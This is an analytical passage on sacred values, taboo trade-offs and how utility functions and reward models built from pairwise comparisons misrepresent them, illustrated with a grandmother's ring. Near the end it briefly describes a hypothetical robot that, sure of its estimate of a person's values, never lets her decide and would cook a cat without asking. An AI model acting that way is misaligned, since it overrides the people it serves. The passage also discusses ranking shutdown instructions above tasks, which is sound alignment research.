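The pseudo-sacred view describes what people do more convincingly than what they say. Tetlock and colleagues accept that when a community declares something sacred, it is stating an "expressed preference", which its members' choices may contradict. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca use the term protected values for values that people say they would not trade, particularly for money, whether or not a whole community shares them. People with such values are often insensitive to quantity. For example, someone who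 thinks it wrong to destroy any ancient forest may judge it no worse to destroy a large one than a small one. People give up nothing by answering this way in a questionnaire, and they may be showing off.

Sloman's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* describes a study in which the political scientist Timothy Ryan offered people extra money if they would let the researchers donate to a lobby group that opposed their views. Relatively few people with strong moral convictions accepted. Refusing meant giving up the money, so those who refused were not just posturing. Still, a bonus for taking part in a study is much easier to turn down than a year's salary.

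Opposition can also soften when people see a trade differently. Tetlock found that people qualified their objections to a market in human organs if he convinced them that it would save lives that would otherwise be lost. Their objections also softened if the poor would get help buying organs and would not be forced by desperation to sell them. Described this way, paying for a kidney begins to look like a way to save one person without exploiting another, which is closer to a tragic trade-off than a taboo one. Fiske and Tetlock describe related work in which reassuring people that everyone involved was reasonably well off reduced their outrage only slightly.

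Societies also change their minds about what money should be able to buy. In the American Civil War, a wealthy man could pay someone to serve in the army in his place, but by the First World War this was no longer acceptable. Conversely, merchants eventually bought land that feudal lords had once regarded as sacred.

Sometimes a sacred rule itself allows a compromise. The code of the Pashtun people of Afghanistan and Pakistan requires hosts to protect their guests, even at the risk of their own lives. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Taliban leader Mullah Omar claimed that he could not surrender Osama bin Laden because he was the country's guest, and asked a council of clerics to judge this claim. According to the 2011 review by Ginges and colleagues, the clerics answered that a guest should not cause problems for his host, so bin Laden ought to leave. They based their answer on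 the code, without weighing hospitality against a reward. The United States ridiculed their discussion and went to war, so we do not know whether bin Laden would have left.

Atran and Axelrod recommend this sort of reinterpretation to negotiators, along with apologies and other signs of respect. The 2011 review gives an example from Israel. When Ariel Sharon's government was removing settlers from Gaza, he berated them for wasting the country's money and endangering its soldiers, which insulted people who were already losing their homes. He realised too late that he should have called them Zionist heroes making yet another sacrifice.

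People can therefore refuse to trade something for money without valuing it infinitely. Ginges and colleagues make this point, because the absolutists in their experiments became less hostile when the other side also gave up something sacred. The same person may also respond differently to the same sum depending on what it is for. The granddaughter may refuse a jeweller's offer of 5,000 euros for her grandmother's ring, but accept it if her daughter needs an operation that costs 5,000 euros, because she is then weighing the ring against her child.

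Leaders can exploit this flexibility, though it does not prove that people were insincere to begin with. Sloman describes how Iran's leaders campaigned to persuade the public that having nuclear weapons was a sacred value that followed from the country's right to autonomy. Even if leaders promote such a value for tactical reasons, their followers may come to hold it sincerely.

### Does treating things as sacred make decisions worse?

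The economist Robin Hanson thinks reverence has a hidden drawback. His paper *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same* (2023) lists 68 features that reportedly go with treating things as sacred, and explains most of them with two hypotheses. The first, from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, is that a shared view of something sacred binds a group together. The second is that people look at sacred things as if from far away, even when they are close. People who examine a thing in detail often disagree about it, and looking from a distance makes it easier to see it the same way as the rest of the group.

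Good decisions usually depend on detail. Hanson's favourite example is medicine. Americans spend about 18% of their national income on it, and he points to trials in which people who randomly received more care were no healthier on average. He argues that patients and voters would question the extra spending more closely if calculating about health did not feel improper. But even if the extra care does little good, people may buy it for reasons other than reverence. Insurance hides the price from patients, and most patients know less than their doctors. The two hypotheses can explain the listed features, but they still need testing against cases not on the list.

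Sloman, a psychologist at Brown University, makes a related criticism. He thinks sacred values are attractive because they spare people the hardest part of a decision, working out how much of one thing to give up for another. A committed vegetarian does not have to weigh the taste of a steak against its price. In politics, this convenience can make it harder to reach agreement. In a study by Morgan Marietta that Sloman describes, students read arguments about issues such as gun ownership and the death penalty. Absolutist arguments changed their opinions no more than arguments about consequences did, but made them more likely to think the issue was too important for ordinary democratic politics. Sloman recommends talking about consequences instead, since people on both sides of the gun debate want fewer murders. He accepts, though, that a good citizen needs some sacred values, such as not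 harming others.

One reply is that weighing consequences often works poorly too. In their 2011 review, Ginges and colleagues note that people are poor at predicting the results of their actions, and suggest that following a moral rule may work at least as well as weighing costs and benefits. Atran and Axelrod give the example of sacred forests, which may preserve what earlier generations learned about the long-term value of leaving trees standing when everyone is tempted to cut firewood. A firm rule is particularly useful when a mistake is permanent. If a town considers every offer for its graveyard on its merits, it could lose the graveyard through a single wrong decision.

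Others argue that reverence gets people to do work they would otherwise neglect. Judges, nurses and scientists often do more than they are paid or could be forced to do, partly because they regard justice, care or truth as more than a job. Someone who agrees with Hanson could answer that people can value these things very highly without treating them as sacred, and would then look after them better. Neither side has shown what would happen to a court or a hospital if its staff stopped revering their work.

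Hanson's criticism is most persuasive when the thing at stake stays the same however people think about it. A drug either works or doesn't, and checking does not harm the patient. But if Raz is right, friendship depends on how people think about it. A man who regularly reviewed his friends and dropped those who weren't worth the trouble might make excellent decisions by his own measure, but he would have no friends in the ordinary sense.

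A holy site resembles both the drug and the friendship in some ways. The community can get three quotes for repairing the cemetery wall without offending anyone, and the graves will probably be better kept as a result, but inviting bids for the cemetery itself would offend people.

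## Can a utility function represent these values?

Economists usually describe what someone wants with a utility function, which gives one option a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it. The numbers need not measure pleasure or money. If a woman prefers her grandmother's ring to a bicycle and the bicycle to a toaster, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 900, 2 and 1. It isn't obvious that any utility function could describe a community that takes quotes for repairing its cemetery wall but won't consider a bid for the cemetery.

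According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a utility function can represent a ranking of finitely many options if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. Completeness means that the person can rank any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent between them.

Transitivity means that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. If an heir preferred a ring to a brooch, the brooch to a watch and the watch to the ring, a utility function would have to give the ring a higher number than itself. Philosophers often argue that this heir would pay a little for each swap and end up with the same heirloom and less money. That argument assumes that people are willing to trade one thing for another they like at least as much, but owners of heirlooms may object to the act of trading.

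When there are infinitely many options, such as every possible sum of money, a third condition, continuity, is useful. A ranking is continuous if it never reverses at the end of a series of ever smaller changes. Suppose the owner prefers the ring to 4,990 euros, to 4,999 euros, and to every other offer in a series approaching 5,000. Continuity rules out her preferring 5,000 euros to the ring. The economist Gérard Debreu proved that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking has a continuous utility function, and *Rethinking Arrow--Debreu* (2025) restates this result. An owner who refuses every sum for the ring can still have a continuous ranking, because losing a ring is not a tiny change.

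### The niece and the ring

Suppose a woman gives her grandmother's ring to her niece for nothing. She refuses a stranger's offer of 5,000 euros for it, and she would keep it if she could not give it to her niece. Like most people, she prefers more money to less. Each of these preferences is easy to understand, but no utility function that depends only on what she owns can fit them all.

Here *u*(ring, 0) is the value of owning the ring with her present savings, and *u*(no ring, 5,000) is the value of not owning it but having 5,000 euros more.

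1. She gives the ring away when she could keep it, so *u*(no ring, 0) is greater than *u*(ring, 0).
2. She likes money, so *u*(no ring, 5,000) is greater than *u*(no ring, 0).
3. By transitivity, *u*(no ring, 5,000) is greater than *u*(ring, 0), and she should accept the stranger's offer.
4. She refuses it, so *u*(ring, 0) is greater than *u*(no ring, 5,000), which contradicts step 3.

The obvious fix is to let the function depend on who ends up with the ring. She may most want her niece to have it, then herself, then a stranger. We can remove the contradiction by assigning 3 to the gift, 2 to keeping the ring and 1 to the sale, which so far describes ordinary generosity.

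Now an uncle offers her 5,000 euros to give the ring to her niece. The niece would have the ring, as with the gift, and the woman would be 5,000 euros richer. Any utility function that depends on who has the ring and rises with her money must rank this outcome above the gift, which she already ranks above keeping the ring. Yet she refuses the offer. Whether she then keeps the ring or gives it to her niece for free, she has chosen an outcome that the function ranks lower.

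She objects to taking money for the ring, and the final distribution of rings and euros does not show whether she took any. A utility function can fit her choices if it scores whole histories, including her actions. For example, it could assign 2 to giving the ring to her niece, 1 to keeping it and 0 to handing it over for payment, and then add *m*/(*m* + 5,000), where *m* is the money she receives.

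| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| She gives the ring to her niece for nothing | 2 |
| She keeps the ring | 1 |
| She sells the ring to a stranger for 5,000 euros | 0.5 |
| She takes 5,000 euros from the uncle and hands the ring to her niece | 0.5 |

This function rises with money, so she would still pick up a banknote in the street. The ring has a value of only 1, but the money term stays below 1 however large *m* becomes, so no price makes selling the ring as good as keeping it.

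### What a fine description can and can't do

In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) examine the strategy of describing outcomes in more detail when someone's choices seem inconsistent. One of their examples comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest offered three pieces of cake takes the middle-sized one, but takes the smallest when the largest is no longer available. No ranking of the three pieces fits both choices. The choices become consistent if we describe each piece by its size relative to the others on offer, because the guest politely takes the next-to-largest piece both times.

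More detailed descriptions let a utility function cover much of what people care about in relationships, such as keeping a promise or receiving something as a gift. This matters for AI design because many systems use a reward function, which scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that such a function cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of each step includes the relevant past. A robot that recorded only who has the ring and how much money everyone has could not represent the aunt's objection to the uncle's offer.

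A utility function can fit any choices if the options are described finely enough. Suppose the woman sells the ring to a stranger for 200 euros the following Tuesday. Someone determined to save the theory could say that selling on a Tuesday is a different act from selling on a Monday. Baccelli and Mongin quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's warning that without limits on redescription "the theory becomes empty". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function explains this by assigning apples a higher value than oranges. Another assigns a value of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. Both fit perfectly, but the second doesn't help predict what the person will buy next week.

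Philosophers have therefore proposed rules for when two outcomes count as different. John Broome's rule is that they must differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This lets us distinguish a gift from a sale, but probably not a sale on Monday from the same sale on Tuesday. But as Baccelli and Mongin note, an observer may find a good reason for a person's choice that was not her own reason. Under a rule based on James Dreier's work, outcomes instead count as different when the person actually has a preference between them. That avoids inventing reasons for her, but it requires finding out how she sees her options, and she may never have thought about them in those terms.

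Baccelli and Mongin want a redescription to be part of a developed theory, not just a way to remove one awkward case. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put the constraints on the utility function. For the ring, a constraint might be that payment of any kind counts against parting with any family gift. This predicts that the woman would also refuse 5,000 euros for her grandmother's brooch, or a holiday as payment for the ring. These predictions could be false, so the theory is no longer empty. The Perth survey, in which people were much less willing to sell a watch from someone close to them than a raffle prize, independently supports distinguishing gifts from other goods.

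### When one value always comes first

In a lexicographic ranking, one consideration decides first and others only break ties, as later letters do in alphabetical order. A community might rank plans for its burial ground by how much land they leave undisturbed, and consider money only when two plans leave exactly the same area. Debreu showed that if area and money can both vary continuously, no real-valued utility function can represent this ranking.

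For any given area, the community prefers that area plus 1,000 euros to the area alone, so a utility function must leave a gap between the values it gives these two options. The gaps for different areas cannot overlap, because the community prefers a larger area to a smaller one however much money comes with either. Every gap contains at least one fraction, such as 3/7, so each possible area would need a different fraction. But area varies continuously, and there are more points on a continuous line than there are fractions, so no utility function can represent these preferences.

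This result matters less in practice than it may seem. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) notes that a utility function always exists when the options are countable, meaning we could put them in a list, even an endless one. If surveyors measure land in whole square metres and banks count money in cents, the options are countable. We can then add the area in square metres to the same money term as before. That term stays below 1, so one square metre always outweighs any sum of money.

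Mathematicians can also represent the continuous case by using something other than a single real number for each plan's value. They can give each plan two numbers and compare the second numbers only when the first are equal. Or they can use a number system without the Archimedean property, which Fiske thought belonged only to market pricing. Such a system includes positive numbers so small that no finite sum of them reaches 1. If a square metre is worth 1 and each euro is worth one of these numbers, no finite amount of euros is worth as much as a square metre. Rizza describes utility functions of this kind for the lexicographic ranking of points on a plane.

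### Any chance of losing the ring

Risk is the harder problem for lexicographic rankings. In standard expected utility theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences can take this form only if they satisfy a continuity condition. The condition requires that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

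Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same people would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 note. Similarly, a woman who says that nothing could make up for losing her ring may wear it to work every day, although it would be safer in a bank.

*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* describes an alternative in which each option has a list of expected utilities, which we compare in order. If keeping the ring comes first on the list, the owner must turn down a job that pays a million euros more if it adds a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the ring. Money matters only when two options carry exactly the same risk of losing the ring, which almost never happens.

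In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that anyone who puts one value absolutely first has three ways to deal with uncertainty, all of them bad. The first is to tolerate no risk to that value, which leads them to refuse the million-euro job.

The second is to make the value absolute only when its loss is certain. The function in the table does this when combined with expected utility. Suppose a museum pays to borrow the ring, and losing it on loan would be as bad as selling it. The owner would lend it for about 51 euros at a 1% chance of loss and for anything over 495,000 euros at a 99% chance, but she would refuse any sum if the loss were certain. Huemer objects that almost nothing is certain, so such an absolute rule would hardly ever apply.

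This objection seems weaker when the rule is about an act such as selling, because people usually know when they are selling something. Huemer considers a similar defence of the rule against intentionally harming the innocent. He replies that we may know what we intend without knowing whether the person is innocent. Similarly, if the granddaughter thinks there is a 5% chance that her ring is the duplicate her aunt secretly bought, she cannot be certain that selling it would break her rule.

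The third way is to set a threshold. Suppose the community forbids any project with more than a 1% chance of damaging the graves, whatever the benefit. A new drain has a 0.6% chance of damaging them, and so does a new path. Each is allowed on its own, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes damage is about 1.2%. Whether the council may build both therefore depends on whether it counts them as one project or two.

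One could answer that the community should set a limit on total risk, so that building the drain uses up most of it and leaves little for the path. This gives consistent answers, but somebody must decide how many years the limit covers. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with absolute priorities can give satisfactory guidance about risk.

Absolute priority may work better for instructions than for risks. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose that an AI system rank an instruction to shut down lexically above its current task, so that no amount of success at the task could justify ignoring the instruction. A clear command either has or hasn't arrived, whereas the condition of a burial ground depends on many small risks that nobody can reduce to zero.

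### The ring or the letters

Suppose the granddaughter may take either her grandmother's ring or her grandfather's letters from their house, but not both. She does not prefer either. Her parents then offer her 50 euros with the ring. She prefers the ring with 50 euros to the ring alone, but still does not prefer it to the letters. If she had been exactly indifferent between the ring and the letters, adding 50 euros would have made her prefer the ring.

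Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's version, in which someone chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one. No single utility function fits such a case, because it must give the letters a higher number than the ring, a lower one or an equal one. A higher or lower number would mean that the granddaughter has a preference, and an equal number would mean that 50 euros is enough to decide her choice.

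Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains that two values can be ranked even if they lack a common unit. An ordinary utility function needs only a ranking, so it can accommodate constitutive incommensurability, where people refuse to put a price on something, but not incomparability, which leaves gaps in the ranking.

Some philosophers doubt that the argument shows any real gaps. The granddaughter may have a preference that she hasn't yet discovered. Or it may be vague which she prefers, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald, so no fact settles which utility function is hers. Ruth Chang holds that the ring and the letters may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. This might help the granddaughter choose rationally, but it doesn't help us assign numbers to them, because one number can only be greater than, less than or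 equal to another.

Economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses avoid the problem, since the granddaughter will take something from the house. But if she would have taken the letters on another day, we can infer little from her choice about which object she values more.

A better way to represent the gap is to use several utility functions and say that she prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) shows that incomplete preferences require such a family of functions, which reduces to a single function when the preferences are complete. For example, one function could measure closeness to her grandmother and another closeness to her grandfather, with a little added to each for money.

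| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 5 | 3 |
| Ring and 50 euros | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Letters | 3 | 5 |

The ring with 50 euros beats the ring alone on both functions, but neither version of the ring beats the letters on both. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest that people who have to choose anyway may combine their utility functions using weights that vary from one occasion to the next. If the granddaughter gives her grandmother 60% of the weight today, the ring scores 4.2 and the letters 3.8. If she gives her 40% tomorrow, the scores are reversed. An observer who assumes she has a single utility function will think she is making mistakes, although she has been clear throughout about what each thing means to her. Developers who ask people to pick the better of two AI outputs, with no option to say they cannot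 rank them, risk the same misunderstanding.

The drawback of using several functions is that they don't determine a choice when they rank the options differently. A machine that represented the granddaughter's values this way could not work out which object to pack for her without asking, and she might not know.

### A food taste and a religious taboo

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that utility theory hides differences between kinds of values. It does not fundamentally distinguish liking a certain flavour of jelly bean from a Muslim's refusal to eat pork. It also does not distinguish well between people who are vegan for their health, for ethical reasons or because of an allergy. Miller imagines a mother telling a household AI system that she likes chocolate croissants, going to Mass and her baby being safe. If the system only gave each a weight, it would miss that she might happily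 swap a croissant for something else but would not swap her baby's safety.

A defender of utility theory can reply that a scale does not have to explain people's motives to predict their choices. A thermometer can give the same reading for a feverish child and a warm bath, though they are warm for different reasons. If one person would eat an unpleasant jelly bean for a euro and another would not eat pork for any sum, their utility functions differ, and their choices reveal the difference. Putting money and a taboo on one scale also doesn't imply that enough money would overcome the taboo, as the function for the ring showed.

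This answers the claim that utility theory cannot represent a taboo, but not Miller's more practical point that knowing what kind of value someone holds helps to predict what they will do in a new situation. Two vegans may have bought the same food for years, one for her health and the other for the sake of animals. Their reasons would help to predict whether each would buy a leather bag. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that without knowing why someone prefers one thing to another, we are unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways they would endorse.

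Two women might each refuse 5,000 euros for a ring, one because she loves the design and the other because it was her grandmother's. If a jeweller then offered each of them a perfect copy plus the 5,000 euros in exchange for the original, the first might well accept, while the second probably wouldn't. Two utility functions can easily represent this difference, but nobody could have told from the earlier refusals which function belonged to which woman.

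## What can a learner recover from people's choices?

Machines that learn from choices work with evidence as ambiguous as the two women's refusals to sell. Most rely on the same statistical model of how people choose, and its assumptions affect what they can learn about rings, cats and holy sites.

### From choices to scores

In a random utility model, each option has a value for the person choosing, plus random noise, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Economists write the total as *U* = *V* + *ε*. The value *V* is usually a weighted sum of the option's features. For a flat, it might be one weight times the floor area minus another weight times the rent. The noise *ε* covers everything else, including mistakes, moods and features that nobody recorded.

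If the noise follows a suitable curve, the model takes a simple form that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score *r*, and the probability that someone chooses A over B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance. If A's score is higher by 1, people choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they choose it 88% of the time. If people choose reply A over reply B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they would choose A over C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared A and C. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score does not change the predictions.

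*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calls this the predominant approach to learning from comparisons. Developers use it to train reward models, adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The method has trouble with choices that never vary. If people choose A over B 73 times out of 100, the best estimate of the difference in score between A and B is about 1. If they choose A every time, there is no best estimate, because a larger difference always fits the choices better. Developers usually limit how large scores can grow, so the score of an object its owner would never part with may depend largely on that limit.

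### A great love of gold

Suppose a model describes objects only by the gold they contain and offers only by their price. Its data show the granddaughter refusing 200 euros, then 1,000, then 5,000 for her ring, which contains 150 euros' worth of gold. If *g* is the weight on a euro's worth of gold and *m* is the weight on a euro in cash, keeping the ring is worth 150*g* and selling it for 5,000 euros is worth 5,000*m*. For her last refusal to be more likely than a sale, 150*g* must be greater than 5,000*m*. The model therefore explains her refusals by inferring that she values gold at more than 33 times its market price.

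A machine that acted on this estimate could spend her savings on gold coins, or swap the ring for a gold bar twice its weight. Further refusals would make the error worse. If she turned down 10,000 euros, the estimate would rise to 67 times the market price.

A different kind of choice would help. If she sells a broken gold chain for its scrap value, no single weight on gold fits both that sale and her refusal to sell the ring, so a modeller can see that something is missing. The modeller could add a feature for "belonged to her grandmother". But if the ring is the only such object in the data, a feature for the ring's design would fit the data just as well. The model would correctly predict that she will keep refusing to sell the ring, but it would have no good basis for predicting whether she would sell her grandmother's brooch.

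The reward models behind chatbots are neural networks that take whole texts as input rather than a short list of features, so they could in principle use a sentence such as "this was my grandmother's". But somebody has to supply that sentence, because a photograph of a ring and a record of its weight do not show who wore it.

### A penalty for taboo trade-offs

A modeller who suspects that people dislike certain trades can add that dislike to the model. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, did this for choices between the present situation and a proposed change:

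*V* = (weight × change in each feature, added up) + *τ* × *I*

Here *I* equals 1 if the proposal makes something sacred worse and something ordinary better, and 0 otherwise. The taboo penalty *τ* should be negative. It applies to a plan that saves money and loses lives, but not to one that spends money to save lives. People may still accept a plan with a penalty if its advantages are large enough.

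To test the model, Chorus and colleagues asked 99 Dutch people who regularly commuted by car to vote for or against 16 imaginary transport plans, which gave 1,584 choices. Each plan raised or lowered the annual tax on every car by 300 euros, each commuter's daily travel time by 20 minutes, serious injuries on Dutch roads by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. Nine of the 16 plans cut tax or travel time while increasing injuries or deaths.

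| Feature | Weight without a penalty | Weight with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 300 euros more tax | −0.98 | −1.05 |
| 20 minutes more travel | −0.52 | −0.57 |
| 100 more serious injuries | −1.11 | −1.01 |
| Five more deaths | −0.79 | −0.69 |
| Any taboo trade-off | – | −0.44 |

The penalty of −0.44 was almost as large as the effect of 20 minutes' extra travel a day, but the evidence for it is weak. It was statistically significant at the usual 5% level on a one-tailed test, which Chorus and colleagues justified by having predicted its sign, but fell just short of significance on a two-tailed test. Adding the penalty barely improved the model's overall fit, although it reduced the average error in predicted support for plans with a taboo trade-off from 3.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

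The commuters also differed a great deal. The model fitted much better when the researchers let the penalty vary between people along a bell curve, so an average penalty probably describes few individuals well. The curve had an average of −0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.53. Taken literally, this means that about a third of people found a plan more attractive because it involved a taboo trade-off. Perhaps a few did, but a bell curve may be the wrong shape.

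The data could not support a separate penalty for each kind of taboo trade-off, so the model applied the same single penalty to a plan no matter how many it involved. The researchers also did not ask the commuters whether they regarded any of the four features as sacred. They relied on earlier psychology research for this, and had no earlier evidence that people think of travel time as an ordinary good.

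### Why leaving out the penalty distorts other weights

Without a penalty, the weights on injuries and deaths were about 10% larger and those on tax and travel time about 10% smaller. Some commuters rejected plans that cut taxes and let more people die partly because they disliked the trade itself. A model with no term for this dislike can fit those rejections by giving deaths more weight or tax cuts less, and the best fit does some of both.

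The two errors compound when an economist calculates what people would pay to prevent a death, because the calculation divides the weight on deaths by the weight on money. Based on the weights in the table, commuters would accept about 48 euros a year in extra tax per death avoided under the standard model, but about 39 euros under the model with a penalty.

*Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger difference in one of its two experiments. The researchers asked 708 Dutch adults to choose between health insurance policies that differed in the monthly premium and in how many patients would die because the insurance did not cover their treatment. The standard model estimated that people would pay 1.98 euros a month to save 1,000 lives, about 3.5 times as high as the 0.57 euros estimated when the researchers added taboo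 penalties to the model. With the penalties, the weight on deaths fell by a third and the weight on premiums more than doubled.

According to the same model, people would also pay about 20 euros a month to avoid choosing a policy that cut premiums while more patients died, so the lower figure does not mean that they cared little about the deaths. The standard model had combined a fixed objection to such trades with a concern that grows with the number of deaths. A government that wanted to know how much more people would pay to save 2,000 lives instead of 1,000 would need to separate the two.

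The penalty may not measure a taboo. In each choice, one policy was cheaper and the other had fewer deaths. Someone who always picked the policy with fewer deaths, without looking at the numbers, would also seem to have a large fixed objection to the cheaper one. Smeele and colleagues acknowledge that some people may follow such rules, and they did not test whether their model predicted new choices better. When they sorted people into groups with similar preferences, they set the penalty to zero in any group where it came out significantly positive, because a liking for taboo trades contradicted the theory. This makes the groups look more consistent with the theory than the unrestricted estimates would.

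In their second experiment, 691 people chose between policies on organ transplants. The average penalty was close to zero, and including it hardly changed the estimate of what people would pay per life saved. The researchers again sorted people into groups, and only the smallest of the four, about 16% of the sample, showed any sign of a penalty.

Before choosing, some of these people had read a script warning that people often overstate what they would pay in surveys and asking them to choose as if the money were real. In *Do we say what we do?* (2026), Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues compared them with those who had not read it. Without the script, religious people would pay 6.69 euros a month more than non-religious people to avoid a taboo trade-off. With it, the difference was less than 2 euros. The study reanalysed the same respondents' choices, so it is not an independent replication,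 but it suggests that a penalty estimated from imaginary choices may partly reflect how people want to appear. Religion also does not reliably predict how strong the penalty is, since the group with the strongest penalties in the insurance experiment was less religious than the largest group.

These experiments concerned strangers' lives, and the penalty would be harder to isolate for an heirloom such as a ring. Selling the ring means both losing it and taking money for it, so a refusal to sell does not show which of the two the owner minds. The woman in the earlier example, who would give her ring to her niece but would not take an uncle's money for doing so, objects mainly to the payment. A learner could discover this only if its data included gifts or loans as well as offers to buy.

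### When a person has to pick one

If the granddaughter has to choose between her grandfather's letters and her grandmother's ring, with or without the extra 50 euros, her choice depends on how much weight she gives that day to each of her two utility functions, one for each grandparent.

Suppose the weight she gives her grandmother is equally likely to be anywhere between 30% and 70%, and the rest goes to her grandfather. A learner fits a Bradley–Terry model to many of her choices, with each of three pairs appearing equally often.

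| Pair | How often she takes the first option | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ring and 50 euros, or ring alone | 100% | 84% |
| Ring and 50 euros, or letters | 56% | 72% |
| Ring alone, or letters | 50% | 34% |

No set of scores fits all three rows. She always takes the ring with the money over the ring alone, so the ring with the money should score much higher. But both options should also score about the same as the letters. The fitted model places the letters between them, so it predicts that she would choose the letters over the ring two times out of three, although she chooses the two equally often.

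Pukdee and colleagues proved that fitting the model generally produces this kind of compromise. When no scores can match people's real preferences, the fit finds the scores whose predictions come closest on average, and pairs that appear more often count for more. So if the data had included more choices between the ring and the letters, the learner's estimates would have been different, even though the granddaughter's values were the same.

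Benavoli and colleagues proved that when a fully rational person with several utility functions is forced to make roughly this kind of choice, she seems to make random mistakes, most often where those functions disagree.

This affects whether a machine will let her decide. In their model, a robot can act, do nothing or let the person decide. If it is certain of its estimate of her values and believes that she makes mistakes, letting her decide is never its best option. Russell's robot, for example, would not call the mother before cooking the cat. A robot that represents its own uncertainty may still ask. Benavoli and colleagues recommend designing robots this way and letting people report that they cannot compare two options. If the person is rational, letting her decide is then never worse than the alternatives.

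### Adding a button for "incomparable"

Developers usually discard comparisons that people cannot make, according to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026). The paper extends the Bradley–Terry model to accept four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable.

In this extension, each option has a separate score for each objective. The answer "the first is better" becomes more likely as the first option's total lead across the objectives grows, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as the objectives disagree more. The ring beats the letters by 2 on closeness to the grandmother and loses by 2 on closeness to the grandfather, so neither leads overall, but the disagreement is large. With simple values for the model's other parameters, the chance that the granddaughter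 answers "incomparable" is about 82%. A Bradley–Terry model could only give the ring and the letters equal scores, as it would for two identical rings.

The extra answer reveals some of what a forced choice hides, but Drago and colleagues proved that it can't reveal everything. With two objectives, the learner can work out both sets of scores, but not which objective is which or how large the conflict between them is. It could infer that the granddaughter cares about two things, but would need another source to learn that one was her grandmother. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of scores would produce the same answers, so no amount of data could separate them. The total across the objectives is the only thing the learner can always recover.

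The work is almost entirely mathematical, and it assumes that the developer already knows how many objectives people have. It also assumes that people answer "incomparable" because their objectives conflict, but they might also do so because the question is unclear or because they refuse to answer it. The granddaughter is certain that she would rather have the ring than 5,000 euros, but she may think it wrong to work out what sum would equal it. If she answers "incomparable" for that reason, the model will wrongly infer that her objectives conflict.

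### An even split can hide a difference

A Bradley–Terry model gives two options equal scores when people split evenly between them, but people may split evenly because they missed an important difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The grandmother's ring and the duplicate the aunt bought are an extreme case of a hidden difference. Strangers comparing photographs of the two would split about evenly, and a model trained on their answers would treat the rings as interchangeable.

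Xing represents this by making people's choices depend on *η* + *β*Δ, where Δ is the difference in value between the options. The number *β* measures how much attention people pay to that difference, and *η* is a habit or bias, such as a tendency to pick the longer answer. (The sum is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other.) If *β* is zero, their choices contain no information about value.

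People's choices show only the combined effect of value, attention and bias. An even split between two options is consistent with no difference in value, a large difference that nobody noticed, or a difference that a bias exactly cancelled. Xing proved that for any values a researcher proposes, some combination of attention and bias reproduces the observed choices. Collecting more choices of the same kind therefore cannot reveal people's values without further assumptions about attention or bias.

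Uneven attention can put the fitted scores in the wrong order even when a majority chooses correctly between each pair of options. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best option, B is second and C is worst. About 60% of people choose A over B and 60% choose A over C, but 88% choose B over C because the difference between those two is easy to see. The fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks B first because B's large win over C raises its score.

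Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Xing found patterns in the votes that were too strong to be chance and that no single set of scores could represent. Uneven attention could explain these patterns, but so could disagreement between voters who want different things from a chatbot.

### Choices that never take place

Comparisons directly show people's preferences only for the pairs they compared. Pukdee and colleagues leave preferences undefined for pairs that never appear in the data. A model can still predict a preference between two such options if a chain of other comparisons connects them, as with replies A and C above. The better the comparisons connect the options, the more accurate the scores tend to be.

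They tested this on real data by training a reward model on each of four collections of 10,000 comparisons, then checking all four models on a general set of questions that another reward model had labelled. Two collections that focused on safety had weak connections to the test questions, and models trained on them were right 74% to 75% of the time. The model trained on a third collection, which had the strongest connections, was right 78% of the time. The collection that matched the test produced the best result, 82%. This collection was less well connected than the third, but its scores were further apart, which makes it harder for small errors to reverse a ranking.

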